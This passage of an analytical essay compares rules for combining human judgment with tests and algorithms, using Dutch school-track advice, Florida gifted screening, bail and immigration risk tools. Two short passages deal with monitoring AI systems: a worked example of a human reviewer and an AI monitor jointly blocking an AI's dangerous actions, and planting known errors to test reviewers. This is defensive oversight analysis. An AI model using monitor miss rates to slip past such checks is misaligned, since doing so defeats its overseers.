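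Letting only the better judges overrule the algorithm would make sense, but it takes many overrides to identify them. If a reviewer is right in 60 of 100 overrides, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%, so the reviewer might be no better than a coin toss. An AI developer who keeps the ten reviewers with the best records out of 100 will keep some who were just lucky, and should check how the ten do on later overrides before relying on them.

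### A Dutch test that can only raise the advice

Dutch schools use the opposite arrangement, in which a test can overrule a person. Primary schools first give each pupil provisional advice on which secondary track to take. The main tracks are vmbo (vocational), havo (leading to college) and vwo (leading to university). Pupils then take a test of language and maths. Since 2014–15 the school's advice has counted for more than the test, and a low score cannot reduce it.

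A high test score used to have little effect on a school's advice. Until 2022–23, a school had to reconsider its advice if the test pointed to a higher track, but it could leave the advice unchanged. Since 2023–24, it has had to raise the advice unless it can explain why that would not be in the pupil's interest. *Monitor schooladvies en doorstroomtoets 2024-2025* (Vreeken, van Aarsen and van Eck, 2026), a report from the Dutch education agency DUO, shows how much the effect of a high score has changed.

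| | Before the duty | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils scoring above their advice whose school raised it | Under 30% | 76% | 71% |
| All pupils whose school raised their advice | About 10% | 24% | 20% |
| Schools that always or nearly always raised it | 8–9% | 58% | 50% |
| Schools that rarely or never raised it | 61–62% | 16% | 18% |

In 2024–25, 28% of pupils scored above their provisional advice. This overstates how often schools underestimated them, because nearly all test results cover two neighbouring tracks, such as havo/vwo, while a school can recommend a single one. A pupil with advice for havo alone can score above or below it but never match it. Among pupils with advice for the most basic vocational track, 93% scored "higher". Many of the increases are therefore small, for example from havo to havo/vwo.

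The share of pupils who score above their school's advice has fallen from 37% since 2020, and Vreeken and colleagues take this as a sign that schools underestimate pupils less often. But the share of test results at havo/vwo or above also fell, from 37% to 32%, so lower test results may explain part of the change.

### Who gains from the Dutch rule

Pupils from disadvantaged homes gain most often. DUO's low-status group is the 15% of pupils whose home circumstances put them at greatest risk of underachieving. In that group, 38% scored above their advice, compared with 14% of the high-status group, and 28% had their advice raised, compared with 20% of all pupils.

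These figures do not show that teachers are biased against disadvantaged pupils. Many high-status pupils already have vwo advice and cannot score above it, just as teachers cannot over-predict a student who gets an A*. Among pupils with the same provisional advice, the groups differ little or not at all. For instance, in both the low-status and high-status groups, 14% of pupils with havo/vwo advice scored at vwo level.

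The evidence of underestimation is clearer for girls. *Verschil in schooladvies tussen jongens en meiden* (Bel and Zhu, 2025) found almost no difference between girls' and boys' test results, but a boy was 4.9 percentage points more likely to have the higher advice than an otherwise similar girl. By the third year of secondary school, girls were more likely than boys to be in a higher track than their school had advised. In England, by contrast, teachers' predictions favour girls.

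The duty to raise advice has barely reduced the gap between girls and boys. In 2024–25, boys were 3.7 percentage points more likely than girls to have provisional advice for havo or above, and 3.4 points more likely after the test. The Dutch government defends the duty partly because it helps girls. According to Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief overgang po-vo* (2026), a letter to parliament, schools now raise the advice of about 21,000 girls a year, up from about 8,500. Most of the gap remains because schools also raise the advice of many boys. A rule that raises the advice of every pupil who scores above it can correct thousands of individual mistakes and still leave most of a group bias in place.

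The test can now raise a teacher's advice but cannot lower it, so advice that is too high stays in place. Hart van Nederland's *Onderzoek* (2026) describes a study by the economist Max Coveney of about 460,000 pupils. Those near the top of a weak class were more likely to get high advice than pupils with the same test score in a stronger class, and experienced teachers showed this tendency more than new ones.

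### What happens to the pupils afterwards

A raised recommendation helps only if the pupil can cope with the higher track. In *Do Test Scores Help Teachers Give Better Track Advice to Students?*, Ichino, Mealli and Viviens (2025) studied this under the older, optional rule. They focused mainly on pupils they call "helpable", who benefit from starting in the higher track. Other pupils would struggle there and have to move down.

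Letting teachers raise their recommendations in response to the test increased the share of pupils successfully placed in more demanding tracks by at least 6%, but it also misplaced 7% of weaker pupils. These percentages refer to different groups, so their difference is meaningless. Ichino and colleagues conclude that banning such increases would make sense only if one gave implausibly great weight to the short-term harm of changing track. Access to the scores also made recommendations fairer to immigrant pupils and those from poorer families.

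The result may not hold under the current rule. When raising the advice was optional, teachers did it for fewer than three in ten of the pupils who qualified, and presumably chose those they thought most likely to succeed. The duty to raise it now also covers pupils whose teachers would not have chosen to do so.

Early evidence is fairly reassuring. Some vocational schools complained in 2026 that optimistic advice was sending them large numbers of pupils who had failed in higher tracks. *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Tielen* (Tielen, 2026), the junior education minister's reply to questions in parliament, cites research by the council of secondary schools which found that the share of pupils moving down after their first year had risen slightly since the change, but much less than the share with raised advice. The track pupils are in by their third year is a better test, but the first group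 under the new rule reached that year only in 2026–27.

Schools' exceptions should be examined as closely as judges' overrides. In the most urban areas, schools raised the advice of 83% of the pupils who qualified, compared with 63% in the least urban areas. A gap this large suggests that the outcome depends partly on the school's habits, though pupils' interests may also differ somewhat between town and country. To find out whether the exceptions help, researchers would need to compare pupils with the same advice and test score whose schools made different decisions.

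The choice of test also matters. Dutch schools could choose among six tests in 2026, and the government reports that results seemed to improve at schools that switched from a digital test to a paper one. If a pupil would qualify for higher advice on one test but not on another, the increase is only partly a correction of the teacher, because it also depends on which test the school chose. PO-Raad's *Themarapportage doorstroomtoets 2024* (2024), from the council of primary schools, asks for less emphasis on compulsory increases, and for a return to a single test if the existing ones cannot be made comparable. The government intends to move to one provider in 2029–30 at the earliest.

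### Testing every child before anyone refers them

A test can also come before the human judgment. *Who Gets into Gifted and Talented Education Programs?* (NBER, 2015) describes a large Florida school district that, until 2005, looked for gifted children by giving IQ tests only to first- and second-graders whom parents or teachers had recommended. The district then began giving every second-grader a short screening test and used the scores to decide who should take the IQ test.

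David Card and Laura Giuliano reported in 2016 that the share of disadvantaged pupils in the gifted programme rose by 180%, with increases of 130% for Hispanic pupils and 80% for Black pupils. These increases started from low levels, but the district had not lowered its standards, and many of the newly identified children had IQs well above the minimum.

The old system failed at its first step, when adults chose which children to refer for testing. Suppose 100 poor children and 100 better-off children would qualify, and adults refer 20 of the first group and 60 of the second. Even a perfect IQ test would then find only 20 and 60. If a screening test instead picks out 85% of the qualifying children in each group, the district finds 85 of each. Checking the referred children more carefully could not have revealed the problem, because the missing children had never been referred.

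The district, Broward County, suspended universal screening in 2010 to save money. The racial and ethnic gaps then returned to their old size, according to the economist Susan Dynarski, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-read*. This reversal makes it more likely that screening caused the improvement.

### Why the higher of two scores runs high

Always taking the higher of two scores biases the result upward, even if neither score is biased. Suppose a student deserves a mark of 60. The teacher's mark is equally likely to be 5 too high or 5 too low, and so is the test's, independently of the teacher's. In three of the four equally likely results, at least one mark is 65, so the higher mark averages 62.5.

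| Teacher's mark | Test mark | Higher mark | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| 65 | 55 | 65 | 60 |
| 55 | 65 | 65 | 60 |
| 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |

The higher mark averages 62.5, so the rule has added 2.5 marks. It has also wasted the second score. The higher mark is always wrong by 5, so its mean squared error is 25, the same as for the teacher or the test alone. Averaging the two marks would halve that to 12.5. If the errors follow bell curves with a standard deviation of σ, the offset is

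$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.56\,\sigma$$

The offset is larger for people whose scores are noisier. If both marks for another student could be off by 10 in either direction, the rule would add 5 marks on average instead of 2.5. So a group that both assessors measure less reliably would gain an advantage, even though the same rule applies to everyone.

Whether the rule helps depends on the errors it starts with. In the next table, the test is the same, but the teacher's marks are on average 5 too low or 5 too high.

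| Teacher's offset | Offset of the higher mark | Squared error, teacher alone | Squared error, higher mark | Squared error, average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | +1.25 | 50 | 18.75 | 18.75 |
| 0 | +2.5 | 25 | 25 | 12.5 |
| +5 | +6.25 | 50 | 56.25 | 18.75 |

Taking the higher of the teacher's mark and the test mark is much better than using the teacher's alone if the teacher tends to mark too low. But it is worse than using either mark alone if the teacher tends to mark too high, as teachers do when they predict A-level grades. England took the higher mark for its 2020 grades, when teachers' marks were too high.

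The Dutch rule lies between the two, because schools can decline to raise the advice. If a school in the first example accepted 71% of the increases without regard to which score was right, the offset would fall from 2.5 marks to about 1.8. It would fall further if the school could recognise lucky test scores.

### Which mistakes each rule allows

| Rule | Mistakes it can correct | Mistakes it leaves or adds |
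|---|---|---|
| A person can veto a model | Errors that the person recognises | Errors that the person misses, and correct decisions that the person overturns |
| A test can raise a person's judgment | Judgments that are too low | Judgments that are too high, and increases due to lucky scores |
| The higher of two scores always counts | Low scores, if the other score is higher | Every score that is too high, unless the other is higher still |
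| Everyone takes a test before any referral | Good candidates whom people would overlook | Good candidates who do badly on the test, unless people can also refer them |

A rule that corrects only one kind of mistake is reasonable when the other kind does less harm. For example, a developer might block an AI's action if either a human reviewer or an AI monitor objects. Suppose each misses 20% of dangerous actions and wrongly objects to 5% of safe ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. Together they would miss only 4% of the dangerous actions but block almost 10% of the safe ones. If an action were blocked only when both objected, they would block 0.25% of the safe actions but miss 36% of the dangerous ones. The first rule helps much less if the reviewer and the monitor tend to miss the same dangerous actions. If they missed exactly the same ones, they would still miss 20% together.

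### Whether a veto is false reassurance

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviews 41 policies and argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight such policies require. The promise of human oversight may then make matters worse, because it lets an agency adopt a poor algorithm and puts the blame on the official who failed to overrule it.

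A formal power to overrule a model may do little to protect the people affected, as US immigration officers' use of a risk tool shows. The tool could recommend either release or detention until June 2017, when it stopped recommending release. Officers could still overrule it. *Risk assessment as policy* reports that they became only slightly more likely to do so, although the tool was now recommending detention far more often. Their supervisors offset even that small increase by overturning more of the officers' decisions to release people. The officers may have trusted the tool or understood the change as an instruction from above.

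Making people responsible for decisions does not by itself make their overrides better. People usually defend overrides by arguing, reasonably, that somebody must answer for decisions that can deny a person their liberty or a place at university. A person can hear an appeal, explain a refusal, and lose their job over a bad decision. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but the rate of misconduct before trial hardly changed.

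Responsibility for a decision can also give people a reason to defer to the model. Albright compared bail cases in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation with cases in which they did not. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common, perhaps because judges expected less blame for mistakes when they followed the algorithm.

The person accountable for a system doesn't have to review each case. Nobody at Ofqual checked every grade in 2020, but its chair had to explain the procedure to MPs and its chief regulator resigned. Green proposes shifting responsibility toward agencies by making them justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works before they rely on that oversight.

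An AI developer can test whether a human veto works by mixing known mistakes into the outputs that reviewers see. If reviewers overrule 3% of ordinary outputs and 60% of the planted mistakes, the veto is useful. If they still overrule 3% of ordinary outputs but only 4% of the planted mistakes, the veto offers almost no protection, even if the policy clearly states that a human has the final say.
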